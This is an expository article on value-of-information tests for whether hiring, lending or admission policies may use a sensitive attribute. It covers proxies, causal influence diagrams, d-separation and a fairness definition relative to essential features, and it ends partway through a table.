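# Value-of-information tests for using a sensitive attribute in decisions

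## Decision policies and why deleting a sensitive attribute is not enough

A decision policy is a rule that turns what an organisation knows about a person into a decision about them, such as whether to hire, lend or admit. People contest the use of some characteristics in these decisions, such as sex, race or parental status, on moral or legal grounds. A value-of-information test is one way to judge whether a policy may use such a characteristic. The test is whether the organisation could do better by its own objective if it knew the characteristic, given other information that the person applying the test specifies in advance. In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) base a definition of fairness on this idea. They apply the test to the objective first, and then work out what policy follows from that objective.

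Deleting the characteristic from the data and basing the policy on the remaining data is the more familiar remedy, but it often fails. The reason it fails is also the reason to look at the objective.

### The parts of a decision problem

Jørgensen and colleagues introduce their approach with the example of a hiring firm. The firm has to decide based on the material each applicant submits. It learns only later how good the person's work is and how many hours they work. Some applicants take parental leave, which reduces their hours.

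The *usable decision inputs* are the variables the firm can observe when it decides, here the application material. The decision is 1 for hiring and 0 for rejecting. Quality of work and hours worked are later outcomes. A *utility function* assigns a number to each combination of decision and outcomes. For example, it might assign zero to a rejected applicant and quality multiplied by hours to a hired one. A *policy* maps inputs to a decision, possibly at random. Hiring everyone whose application scores above 70 is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. A policy's expected utility is its average utility over the people who might apply. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected utility among the policies that use a given set of inputs, so a different policy may be optimal if the inputs change.

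Parental leave is the *sensitive attribute* here. The usable decision inputs might include it, if the firm asks about it on the form, or they might be limited to the rest of the application.

### Attribute exclusion and its appeal

*Attribute exclusion*, which computer scientists also call "fairness through unawareness", means removing the sensitive attribute from the policy's inputs. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of leaving gender and ethnicity off résumés in hiring.

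Excluding the sensitive attribute is appealing because anyone can check a list of inputs without statistics or agreement on what a fair outcome would look like. Exclusion also guarantees that two applicants who differ only in the sensitive attribute get the same treatment, and it fits the law. Sharma (2026), writing from the lending industry in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, explains that American antidiscrimination law recognises two theories of harm. *Disparate treatment* is the use of a protected attribute to issue decisions, and *disparate impact* is a disproportionate effect of a neutral-looking process on some group. Lenders typically guard against disparate treatment by building their models without the protected attributes.

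The guarantee covers only applicants whose other inputs are identical, though, and the other inputs are seldom distributed alike across groups.

### A failure in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm, and 500 of them will take parental leave. Assume everyone's work is equally good and the firm's utility is +1 for each hire who takes no leave, −1 for each hire who does, and 0 for each rejection. If the application form asks about leave and applicants answer truthfully, the optimal policy hires the 500 who will not take leave and rejects the rest.

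Now the firm deletes the question, but another entry in the application still matches the answer for 95% of the people in each group. Of the 500 applicants whose entry indicates "no leave", 475 will take no leave and 25 will take it. Hiring one of them yields 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average, so under the optimal policy the firm hires them all. Hiring an applicant whose entry indicates leave yields −0.90 on average, so the firm rejects all of those applicants.

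| What the firm can observe | Hired among those taking no leave | Hired among those taking leave | Total expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental leave itself | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 500 |
| Only the entry that matches it for 95% | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 450 |
| Neither | the same share of both groups | the same share of both groups | 0 |

Deleting the attribute changed 50 of 1,000 decisions, and the firm kept 90% of the utility it had gained from sorting applicants by parental leave. Nobody at the firm had to intend this. Anyone who fits a model to maximise that utility will arrive at this policy, because the entry is the best remaining predictor of what the utility rewards.

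Whether deletion works, however, depends on how common the attribute is, how well the other inputs predict it, and how much the attribute affects the utility. In a pool of 2,000 applicants of whom only 60 (3%) will take leave, with the same 95% match within each group, the entry indicates leave for 57 of the 60 but also for 97 of the other 1,940. Only 37% of these 154 applicants will take leave, so hiring one of them still yields +0.26 on average. The optimal policy therefore ignores the entry and hires everyone, and deletion ends the unequal treatment. If the penalty for hiring a leave-taker rises from 1 to 3, the optimal policy rejects all 154, and the unequal treatment continues despite deletion.

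### Proxies in practice

A *proxy* for a sensitive attribute is an input from which one can partly or wholly infer that attribute. Sharma lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. A proxy may also be a combination of inputs that aren't very revealing alone; *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites a person's browsing history. Combining inputs can make the inference more accurate. If three inputs each match a two-valued attribute for 80% of people, with independent errors, the majority of the three matches it for about 90%.

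Average measures of association can miss a proxy. Sharma's example is an input that equals 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for a few of its members. The input is nearly useless for predicting membership in general, but a value of 1 proves membership, and a flexible model can split on that value. Sharma therefore looks at an input's most revealing region and measures how revealing it is by the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely a value in that region is for members of the group than for others. In both versions of the hiring example, the Bayes factor is 19 (95% against 5%). At a base rate of 50%, this makes membership 95% certain. At a base rate of 3%, reaching 95% certainty would take a Bayes factor of about 614.

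Résumés contain many such traces even after the names are removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés set in Singapore by adding languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities associated with four ethnicities and two genders. Language models inferred both attributes with high accuracy, and languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity. In screening, the models favoured résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Because the researchers added the markers themselves, the experiment shows what models can do with them but not how often they appear in real applications. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) used text closer to ordinary writing and found that gender remained recoverable from German résumés written by language models after both anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording.

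A single line on a résumé may be enough for a model to infer race. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment that added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). Colleges also differ in prestige and region, so a difference in outcomes need not come from race. But much of the bias went away when the experimenters removed a direction associated with race, which they had found with separate data, from the models' internal states. Inference of race is therefore the most likely explanation.

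*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), however, found that plain exclusion outperformed explicit fairness interventions on synthetic lending data. The paper offers one possible explanation: the synthetic attributes were only weakly correlated with the legitimate inputs, and real lending data may contain stronger proxies. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where exclusion works as intended when proxies are weak.

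Lenders also delete proxies for the sensitive attribute, but Sharma notes that their models then predict less well. A more basic problem is deciding which proxies to delete. Length of credit history carries information about both creditworthiness and age. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet lenders have come to regard them as acceptable. Sharma also discusses a narrower definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. Sharma objects that this makes an input's status depend on one prediction task. That is a fair objection when the aim is to find suspicious inputs at scale. For judging a policy, the dependence seems more like an advantage, because the same input can be harmless under one objective and a means of discrimination under another.

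A list of permitted inputs therefore cannot determine whether a policy's use of the sensitive attribute is legitimate, which also depends on the objective and the other inputs. To judge legitimacy, we need to trace how information about the attribute reaches the utility, and we can do this with causal graphs.

### Causal graphs and d-separation

A *causal graph* consists of nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows, which stand for direct causal influence. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. For the firm, one such graph has these arrows:

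- parental leave → application material ← quality of work → utility
- parental leave → hours worked → utility
- application material → decision → utility

Information can travel along a path in either direction, with or against the arrows. Whether it gets through depends on which variables the observer already knows and on the pattern at each intermediate node. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, set out the three patterns:

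- In a *chain*, such as parental leave → hours worked → utility, information passes unless the observer knows the middle node. Somebody who already knows the hours learns nothing more along this path from hearing about the leave.
- In a *fork*, such as application material ← quality of work → utility, the middle node is a common cause. Again information passes unless the observer knows it.
- In a *collider*, such as parental leave → application material ← quality of work, two arrows meet, and the rule is reversed. Information passes only if the observer knows the middle node or something further downstream of it.

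A standard illustration of a collider is an alarm that either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off. The two causes are unrelated, but once the alarm rings, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. In the hiring graph, suppose that parental leave makes an application look weaker than the person's work deserves. Then among applicants whose material looks equally strong, those who take leave will tend to be the better workers. This is one way exclusion can prevent a firm from correcting biased data.

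A path is open if information passes at every intermediate node, and two variables are *d-separated* by a set of known variables if no path between them is open. D-separated variables are independent given the known variables, whatever the probabilities, so learning one gives no further information about the other. An open path means only that some assignment of probabilities to the graph would make the two variables dependent. They may still be independent in a particular case.

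### Influence diagrams

The hiring graph is a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph with decision and utility nodes. The decision is a *decision node*, so the policy sets its probabilities instead of their being fixed, and the arrows into it show what the policy can observe. Utility is a *utility node*, the quantity whose expected value the policy should maximise.

In such a diagram, attribute exclusion removes only the arrow from the sensitive attribute to the decision. The hiring graph never had that arrow, yet parental leave still reaches the decision through the application material.

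This kind of inference is ordinary. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve someone's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it infers activity from a fitness tracker's step count, and nobody objects to that inference. An optimal policy infers what it can about any hidden variable that affects utility.

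Suppose that the firm in the hiring graph could observe quality of work directly and decided on that alone, so that the arrow into the decision comes from quality instead of the application material. Suppose also that the firm cared only about quality, so that the arrow from hours worked to utility disappears. Quality then d-separates parental leave from utility, which means that parental leave carries no information about utility once the firm knows quality. The path through hours worked no longer reaches utility. Every other path is blocked twice, first at the application material, a collider that the firm does not observe, and then at quality, a fork that it does observe. Jørgensen and colleagues read the same independence from their own graph of the example.

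Restoring the arrow from hours worked to utility opens the path from parental leave through hours to utility. A firm that knew exactly how good each applicant's work was might then still gain from knowing who will take leave. The two cases have the same inputs and applicants and differ only in the firm's objective.

### Where the approach comes from

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is an early source on what a piece of information is worth to a decision-maker. Its formula compares the best achievable expected utility with and without the information. Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams in the 1980s. Around 2000, Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon, and then Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson, used d-separation to find observations that an optimal decision can ignore. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues extended this work to variables that the decision-maker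 does not observe but might want to, and applied the result to fairness.

Everitt and colleagues discuss graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s, where men had a higher admission rate than women, largely because women applied to more competitive departments. They compare two imaginary universities that both base admission on the applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students. The other wants to tilt the student body towards one gender, and uses department choice as a proxy. The causal path from gender to admission is the same at both, so an inspector could not distinguish them by looking at the inputs and the path. They differ in their objectives, and only the second university may gain from knowing an applicant's gender. Everitt and colleagues concede that an outsider may be unable to discover a university's objective. This is less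 of a problem for a machine-learning system, because the people who train it choose the objective and know which inputs it has.

Jørgensen and colleagues turned this kind of analysis into a condition on the utility function. Their paper first circulated in June 2023 and was published in the *Journal of Causal Inference*, volume 14, issue 1 (2026), according to the journal's EconPapers page.

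## How the value of an attribute is measured, given the other inputs

The *value of information* (VoI) of a variable is how much observing it before deciding raises the best achievable expected utility. Decision analysts mostly use this concept, introduced by Howard, to judge whether a survey or an inspection is worth its price. As with a survey, the VoI of a sensitive attribute depends on the utility function, the possible decisions and what else the decision-maker can observe, so the same attribute can be valuable in one setting and worthless in another.

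### Definition

Write S for the sensitive attribute, M for a set of other inputs, and V(M) for the highest expected utility that a policy can achieve using M alone. The value of S relative to M is then

V(M and S) − V(M)

and S *has value* relative to M if this difference is greater than zero. This is the form in which Jørgensen and colleagues use the concept. M does not have to match the inputs that the decision-maker really has. It may include variables that nobody can observe in time, such as an applicant's future quality of work, in which case the comparison is between two hypothetical policies. (Their definition of fairness makes use of this, with "essential features" in the place of M.) The only restriction is that neither S nor anything in M may be a consequence of the decision. A lender cannot decide on a loan by looking at what the borrower did with the money.

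*Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) also uses the name "value of clairvoyance" and notes that the difference between the two values only approximates what the information is worth in money. The stricter measure is the *buying price*, the most the decision-maker would pay for the information. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, buying price and gain in expected utility are guaranteed to rank sources of information in the same order only if the utility function is linear or exponential. This matters little for a fairness test, which depends only on whether the value is zero. As long as the decision-maker prefers more money to less, the buying price is zero exactly when the gain in expected utility is zero.

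### A loan example

Suppose a lender gains 1 if a borrower repays a loan, loses 3 if the borrower defaults, and gets 0 if it refuses the loan. If an applicant repays with probability p, lending yields p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, which is positive when p is above 75%. The applicants come from two groups of equal size, A and B. The lender knows nothing else about them, so M is empty.

Suppose the repayment rates are 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and 70% overall. A lender who cannot tell the groups apart would lose an average of 0.2 per loan by lending to everyone, and so does best to refuse everyone. A lender who knows the groups lends only to A and earns an average of 0.2 per loan. The average gain over all applicants is 0.1, which is the value of knowing the group.

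If the repayment rates are instead 90% for A and 80% for B, a lender who cannot tell the groups apart lends to everyone and earns 0.4 on average. A lender who can tell them apart expects 0.6 from each member of A and 0.2 from each member of B, so it also lends to everyone and earns 0.4 on average. Knowing the group therefore has no value, even though members of B are twice as likely to default.

| Repayment rates in A and B | Possible decisions | Best result without the group | Best result with the group | Value of the group |
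|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | refuse, lend | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 90% and 80% | refuse, lend | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 90% and 80% | refuse, lend, lend a larger sum | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Information has value only if it changes the best decision for somebody. With two possible decisions, this happens when one group's repayment rate is above the break-even point and the other's is below it. A smaller gap between the groups can therefore give the information more value than a larger one. If the break-even point is between 74% and 76%, knowing the group has a value of 0.02 when the rates are 76% and 74%, but no value when they are 99% and 76%.

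In the last row of the table, the lender can also offer a larger loan, which brings in 2 if the borrower repays and loses 10 in a default. This loan is the better choice for group A, where it yields 0.8 on average, but not for group B or for an applicant whose group is unknown, so knowing an applicant's group has value again.

The decision can also be a prediction. Suppose a credit bureau forecasts each applicant's probability of repayment and wants to minimise the squared error. Then the group has value whenever the two groups' repayment rates differ. If the rates are 90% and 80%, knowing the group reduces the expected squared error by 0.0025. The bureau would therefore gain from knowing the group even if the lender who uses its forecasts to approve or refuse loans would not.

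### Why the value is never negative

Someone who observes both M and S can still use any policy based on M alone, so the best result with S cannot be worse than the best result without it.

This argument is about the best policy, and finding that policy requires knowing the true probabilities, which real lenders have to estimate. In the example with repayment rates of 90% for group A and 80% for group B, a lender might have records of ten past borrowers from each group and lend wherever the recorded repayment rate is at least 75%. If it pools all twenty records, it wrongly refuses everyone about 7% of the time, and its average result is 0.37. If it treats the groups separately, it wrongly refuses group A about 7% of the time and group B about 32% of the time, and its average result falls to 0.35. Group B's error rate is high because ten records are a small sample and 80% is close to the break-even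 point. The value of the group is still zero by definition, and the loss of 0.02 comes from estimation error. So a drop in a model's performance after its developers add a sensitive attribute does not show that the attribute has negative value.

The argument also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the decision-maker knows. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measured how much a player who forgets earlier observations would gain from a perfect memory. They observed that remembering more can leave a player worse off when there are two players, though this can't happen to a single decision-maker.

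### How the other inputs change the value

In the earlier example with repayment rates of 80% and 60%, the lender might also see a postcode that carries information about repayment only through the group. If the postcode identifies the group perfectly, a policy based on it already earns 0.1, so the value of also knowing the group falls to zero.

When the postcode is a less accurate guide to the group, knowing the group still has some value. Suppose the postcode matches the group for 90% of the people in each group. Applicants with an A postcode then repay at a rate of 78%, and lending only to them earns 0.06 per applicant. Knowing the group would raise this to 0.1, so it adds 0.04. If the postcode matches for 75% of people or fewer, it doesn't help the lender, and knowing the group adds the full 0.1.

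Measuring value relative to a policy's other inputs calls for caution because, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, S may have no value relative to those inputs only because the policy can reconstruct it from them. If postcode perfectly reveals group membership, a lender who uses postcode treats the two groups exactly as a lender who observes the group would, so a value of zero here is no evidence that the policy treats the groups alike.

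Another input can also make S more valuable. In an example from the same paper, a college decides on admission, and its utility is the ability of each applicant it admits and zero for each applicant it rejects. Ability follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. S is +1 or −1 with equal probability and has nothing to do with ability. But grades are biased: an applicant's grade is ability + αS, where α is the size of the bias. With α set to 1, the results are as follows:

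- If the college observes nothing, it can do no better than 0, and S does not help because it carries no information about ability. Its value is 0.
- If the college observes the grade, its best policy is to admit everyone with a positive grade, which yields 0.24 per applicant. If it also observes S, it can subtract the bias, recover each applicant's exact ability and admit everyone whose ability is positive. This yields 0.40, so S has a value of 0.16.
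- If the college observes ability directly, S has no value.

S is therefore worthless alone and valuable alongside the grade, because it helps the college interpret the grade.

### A test on the graph

All of these calculations require probabilities. Often people know only which variables influence which others, but that can be enough to show that an attribute has no value. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for influence diagrams with a single decision. The test first adds an arrow from S to the decision if there isn't one already. If S is then d-separated from the utility, given the decision and the other inputs, it has no value, whatever the probabilities. Otherwise, S is *d-connected* to the utility and the graph *admits* value for S, which means that S has value under at least one assignment of probabilities.

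If there are several utility nodes, only those downstream of the decision count toward the attribute's value. A lender, for example, gains nothing from foreseeing profits or losses that its decision cannot affect.

The same check applies to inputs that the policy already has. An input is a *requisite observation* if it is d-connected to the utility given the decision and the remaining inputs. An optimal policy does not need any input that is not requisite. The set of known variables must exclude the input under test, because a known variable is trivially d-separated from everything else. Everitt and colleagues note that Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 criterion fails for this reason if taken literally.

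Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' future grades from their gender and high school. In this imaginary cohort, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the quality of the student's education, and that quality determines the grade. Gender influences none of these. The high school is therefore a requisite observation, but gender is not. The university does not observe race, which has no value as long as the university observes the high school, because race is connected to the grade only through the school. If the university stops using the high school, the graph admits value for race. Removing a proxy from the inputs can therefore raise the value of the attribute behind it. Everitt and colleagues use a separate concept, response incentives, to address whether an optimal prediction changes with an applicant's race.

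To test S relative to hypothetical inputs M, Jørgensen and colleagues redraw the graph so that the only arrows into the decision come from M. They then check whether S is d-connected to the utility given M.

### Tracing the paths by hand

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a way to run the test with a pencil. The following lending graph is modelled on their illustration:

- group → credit score ← reliability → profit
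- loan purpose → loan amount → profit
- credit score → decision → profit
- loan amount → decision

The lender observes the credit score and the loan amount, and the utility is the profit. To test whether the applicant's group can have value, proceed as follows:

1. Check that the group is not downstream of the decision. It isn't, so the test applies.
2. Mark the decision and every input except the variable under test. Here this means marking the decision, the credit score and the loan amount.
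3. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to a utility node. Profit is one step away, so the decision can influence it.
4. Go backwards from profit, against the arrows. This leads to the decision, the loan amount and reliability. The first two have marks, so the trace stops there. Reliability has no mark, so the trace can continue backwards from it or turn and go forwards.
5. Go forwards from reliability to the credit score. A trace that arrives at a marked node while going forwards must turn and go backwards, and from the credit score this leads to the group.

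The trace reaches the group, so knowing the group could be valuable to the lender. The trace doesn't reach the loan purpose, because it stops when it arrives at the loan amount against the direction of the arrow. Once the lender knows the loan amount, it therefore gains nothing from also knowing the purpose, whatever the probabilities.

The trace turns at the credit score because of the collider rule, which also explains the result for the college, where the grade played the same role. If the lender did not observe the credit score, the score would have no mark and no outgoing arrow, so the trace would end there. If the lender observed reliability itself, the trace would stop at the first step back from profit. In both cases, knowing the group would have no value to the lender. The procedure is also called the "Bayes ball" algorithm because the trace bounces off nodes like a ball.

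An input therefore adds no value if it depends only on inputs already in use and random noise. In the 2019 paper's fitness example, the system that recommends a calorie intake receives a step count and an estimate of walking distance, which depends on the step count and random noise. The estimate is not a requisite observation because it contains no information about physical activity beyond what the step count provides. Similarly, a lender who already uses surnames and postcodes gains nothing from an estimate of race that depends only on those two inputs, because an optimal policy can already use whatever they reveal about race.

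If a variable has value but is missing from the inputs, the decision-maker may infer it from the other inputs or find a way to observe it. As examples of observing it, Everitt and colleagues mention a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards and a company that orders an extra market analysis.

### What the graph can prove

The test is *sound*, meaning that if S is d-separated from the utility, S has no value under any probabilities that fit the graph. This is because d-separation makes the expected utility of each possible decision, given the other inputs, the same for every value of S. So a policy that replaces S with a fixed value and uses the other inputs as usual does just as well as one that uses the real value.

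The test is also *complete*, which means that no test based on the graph alone could rule out value in more cases. Proving this requires showing that every d-connected S has value under some assignment of probabilities. Showing that d-connected variables can be dependent isn't enough, because S might affect the spread of the utility but not its average, or affect the average without changing the best decision, as in the loan example with rates of 90% and 80%. Nielsen and Jensen overlooked this gap in an earlier attempted proof.

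In 2021, Everitt and colleagues showed how to construct an assignment that gives S positive value for any graph in which S is d-connected to the utility. In their construction for the lending graph, group and reliability are independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1. The credit score is the product of the two, the decision is also +1 or −1, and profit is the decision multiplied by reliability. The other variables play no part. A lender who sees only the credit score learns whether group and reliability have the same sign, but not the sign of either. Reliability is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so every policy available to this lender has an expected profit of 0. A lender who also knows the group can multiply it by the score to recover reliability, choose the matching decision and earn 1 every time. The group therefore has a value of 1.

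This example shows only that knowing the group can have value under this graph; it is not a realistic model of lending. For two lenders with the same graph, knowing the group can have value for one and none for the other, depending only on the probabilities and the size of the gains and losses.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that a graph can overstate a decision-maker's incentives. They respond that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all assignments of probabilities, by a theorem of Christopher Meek, and suggest that the theorem could likely be adapted to incentives. The loan example counts against this suggestion. Group and repayment are independent only if the two repayment rates are exactly equal, which would be a coincidence. But the group has no value whenever both rates are above 75% or both are below it. When there are only a few possible decisions,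 it is common for an attribute to predict the outcome and still have no value. D-connection by itself is therefore weak evidence of value, but it is a reason to estimate the value from data, as researchers have done for medical decisions.

How much an attribute is worth also depends on the probabilities, but sometimes the graph alone is enough to rank attributes by value. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) derives such rankings from the positions of variables in an influence diagram, without any numbers. For example, suppose groups differ in repayment only because their members differ in income. If income d-separates group from profit, given the decision and the other inputs, then knowing an applicant's income is worth at least as much as knowing the applicant's group.

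All of this assumes that the graph is correct, which for this test means that every independence it implies holds in reality. The arrows do not have to represent causes. A missing arrow is more dangerous than an extra one because it can lead to the false conclusion that an attribute has no value, while an extra arrow can only make value seem possible where there is none.

### Several decisions

The 2021 test covers a single decision, such as training a model to make predictions or choosing one policy in advance for a whole series of steps. But many organisations decide in stages. A university may draw up a shortlist and later choose whom to admit, perhaps without keeping everything it knew at the first stage.

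van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, gave the first complete test for several decisions. It applies to *soluble* graphs, in which the decision-maker can optimise each decision without knowing what rules the earlier decisions followed. A graph is always soluble if the decision-maker remembers all earlier observations and decisions. The test consists of removing the arrows from nonrequisite observations one at a time. Each removal can make another observation nonrequisite, for instance if an early decision used an input only to pass it on to a later decision that does not need it. The order of removal makes no difference to the final graph. An input can have value for a decision if and only if its arrow is still there at the end. The researchers added the test to pycid, an open-source software library for influence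 diagrams.

Completeness was harder to prove for multiple decisions than for one. With one decision, it can be enough to make the input a coin toss and set the utility to 1 if the decision matches it and 0 otherwise. Someone who sees the coin gets 1 and someone who doesn't gets 0.5 on average, so the coin has a value of 0.5. This may fail when there is a second decision further along the path to the utility, because the second decision can match the coin even if the first ignores it. van Merwijk and colleagues get around this with a hidden string of digits. The first decision determines which digit is visible at the second, and the second is rewarded for correctly naming a digit and its position. The position shows what the first decision was, so the utility can include a separate reward for matching the coin at the first stage. Only a decision-maker who sees the coin at that stage can be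 sure of both rewards. In the university's case, an attribute might therefore have value for the shortlist even if the final committee also has access to it.

The problem is still partly open for insoluble graphs, in which the decision-maker forgets important past observations. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) examined a proposed test and proved that some of its conditions are necessary for ruling out value, but did not prove this for the rest.

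In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask how much a piece of information could be worth when the objective is not yet known. They fix the order of decisions, the probabilities and what the decision-maker can observe, let the payoffs vary, and find the largest factor by which the extra information could multiply the best expected payoff. In one of their examples, good and bad used cars are equally common and a buyer cannot tell them apart. A perfect inspection can at most double the buyer's expected gain.

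The same limit holds for any two-valued sensitive attribute in a single decision. A decision-maker who does not know the attribute can treat everyone in the way that is best for the group that contributes more to the total, which secures at least half of what full knowledge would bring. But the limit holds only if no payoff is negative. In the loan example, where a default costs 3, knowing the group raised the lender's best result from 0 to 0.1, a gain that cannot be expressed as a finite factor. With several decisions, the largest factor is also hard to compute. Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even if the decision-maker forgets nothing and the extra information is complete. The computation becomes manageable when the decision-maker can confuse only a few situations at a time.

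## The definition of fairness relative to essential features

In the Berkeley comparison, both universities base admission on the applicant's choice of department, but only the one that wants to tilt the student body towards one gender may gain from knowing an applicant's gender. Everitt and colleagues introduced the comparison in 2019 in response to Judea Pearl, who had argued that the real university did not discriminate against women, because gender affected admission only through the department an applicant chose. Pearl's argument assumes that the university used department choice only to fill its departments, and not to admit fewer women by lowering the admission rates of the departments they preferred.

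Labeling each causal path as fair or unfair can separate the two cases, but the labels depend on what the university is trying to do. Everitt and colleagues instead directly examine whether knowing gender would help the university achieve its objective.

The 2019 test can give the wrong answer because it measures that value relative to the inputs the university already has. Suppose the second university counts +1 for each man it admits, −1 for each woman and 0 for each rejection. Two departments receive equal numbers of applicants, 90% of them men in the first and 90% women in the second. The university averages 0.4 per applicant by admitting everyone who applies to the first department and nobody who applies to the second. If it knew each applicant's gender, it would average 0.5, so gender has a value of 0.1.

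Now suppose that only men apply to the first department and only women to the second. Department choice alone then earns the university 0.5, and gender adds no value. The university discriminates more thoroughly than before, but gender is no more valuable to it than to the university that only wants to fill its places.

### The definition

Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by changing what the test compares. In place of the available inputs they put a set of *essential features*, written F, which are legitimate grounds for the decision even if they correlate with the sensitive attribute S. A utility function is *F-VoI-fair* if S has no value of information relative to F:

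V(F and S) − V(F) = 0

As before, the features in F need not be observable in time for the decision, but none of them may be a consequence of it. If a firm's essential feature is quality of work, then "quality of work" must mean how good the applicant's work would be if the firm hired them.

The difference is zero exactly when, for each possible combination of essential features, a single decision is best for every value of S. If two applicants are alike in all essential features and differ only in S, then under a fair utility function, a decision-maker who knew those features could never do better by accepting one and rejecting the other.

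Whether a utility function satisfies the definition does not depend on the policy or on the inputs available for decisions. If a firm deletes a question from its application form, it changes what its policy can do, but not whether its utility function satisfies the definition.

Most fairness criteria restrict the policy and leave the utility function unchanged. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that such a restriction still changes the objective, because prohibiting a policy has the same effect as assigning it a utility of minus infinity. They prefer to change the objective openly.

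### Why the comparison is not with the available inputs

The segregated departments show one reason to use F. When the inputs contain a good proxy for S, S adds little to them, even if the objective strongly rewards discrimination.

Biased inputs cause the opposite error. The college in the earlier example gains from knowing an applicant's group because it can then correct a biased grade, so its utility function would fail a test against the available inputs. The utility function passes when the test is relative to ability, because S has no value once ability is known.

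In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object to using value of information at all, because it counts variables the decision-maker cannot observe and so overstates what shapes a policy. For example, a pilot would gain from knowing the altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. They propose looking instead for *response incentives*, which exist for a variable when every optimal policy causally responds to it.

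The objection is a good one for predicting what a policy will do, but the overstatement seems useful for judging an objective. An employer that would turn away future parents if it could identify them has an objectionable goal even while nothing on the application form identifies them, and one new question on the form could identify them.

### Choosing the essential features

Jørgensen and colleagues leave the choice of F to knowledge of the field and ethical judgement, and offer two rules of thumb:

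- A feature is essential if it would be legitimate to use it even if it turned out to correlate substantially with S.
- The essential features together should be such that, if the decision-maker knew them all, it would be illegitimate to use S as well.

The first rule excludes features that seem acceptable only while the groups do not differ in them. The second helps find essential features missing from the list. Suppose someone lists only academic performance as essential for the university that wants to fill its departments. Gender may still have value relative to performance, because it helps predict which department an applicant has chosen and therefore whether it has a place for them. This use of gender is innocent, so department choice is missing from the list.

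Jørgensen and colleagues suggest the recovery rate that an applicant's patients would have as an essential feature for hiring medical staff. Nobody knows this rate at the time of hiring, but a hospital could defend using it even if it differed between groups. If the hospital's utility function also counts the opinions of colleagues who are biased towards one group, group membership predicts which of two applicants with the same recovery rate scores higher, and the function may fail the definition.

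The same utility function can pass with one choice of F and fail with another. For example, suppose an employer hires for heavy physical work, its utility is the strength of the people it hires, measured from the break-even point, and one group is stronger on average. If strength is essential, the function passes. If nothing is essential, F is empty and the function fails, because the employer would gain from knowing an applicant's group and could then hire only from the stronger one. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that anyone who finds the policy recommended when strength is essential unacceptable may not really regard strength as essential to the job.

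The simulated mathematics department is a harder case. It has 100,000 applicants, a third of them from a disadvantaged minority, and admits half. Its utility is the number of admitted students who graduate. The obvious essential feature is whether an applicant would graduate, and with that feature the utility function meets the definition of fairness.

Its consequences depend on the data, however. If the department sees a test score, a résumé score and the applicant's group, minority applicants are more likely to graduate than others with the same two scores, and an optimal policy favours them. Without résumé scores, minority applicants are less likely to graduate than others with the same test score, because they have weaker résumés on average and, in the simulation, weaker résumés go with lower graduation rates. An optimal policy then sets a higher test threshold for the minority. Jørgensen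 and colleagues think many people would find this incentive unfair, and they propose the test score as the essential feature instead, in which case the utility function fails.

This is in tension with the college example, where a test against the grade gave the wrong answer. In both cases, a decision-maker has a score and could interpret it better by knowing the group. The score is treated as essential in only one case, and that choice depends on a judgement about which use of the group is acceptable, not on the mathematics.

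Jørgensen and colleagues accept judgements of this kind as the final test. They appeal to *reflective equilibrium*, a method in moral philosophy in which people work out what a general principle implies for particular cases and revise the principle if the implications seem wrong. They apply the method to both the definition and F. A later section discusses objections to relying on intuition. Other approaches need a similar judgement, for instance about which causal paths are unfair.

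The rules still don't fully settle which features count as essential. For predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Jørgensen and colleagues choose only the degree of the charge, misdemeanour or felony, because they argue it would be legitimate to use even if it correlated strongly with race. One could argue the same for the number of prior offences, which is also in their data, but they don't explain why they don't treat it as essential.

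Adding features to F also has a cost. Suppose that academic performance is unrelated to gender and department, and return to the university that counts +1 for each man and −1 for each woman. Gender has the following value to it:

| Essential features | 90% of each department's applicants share a gender | Each department's applicants all share a gender |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Performance and department | 0.1 | 0 |

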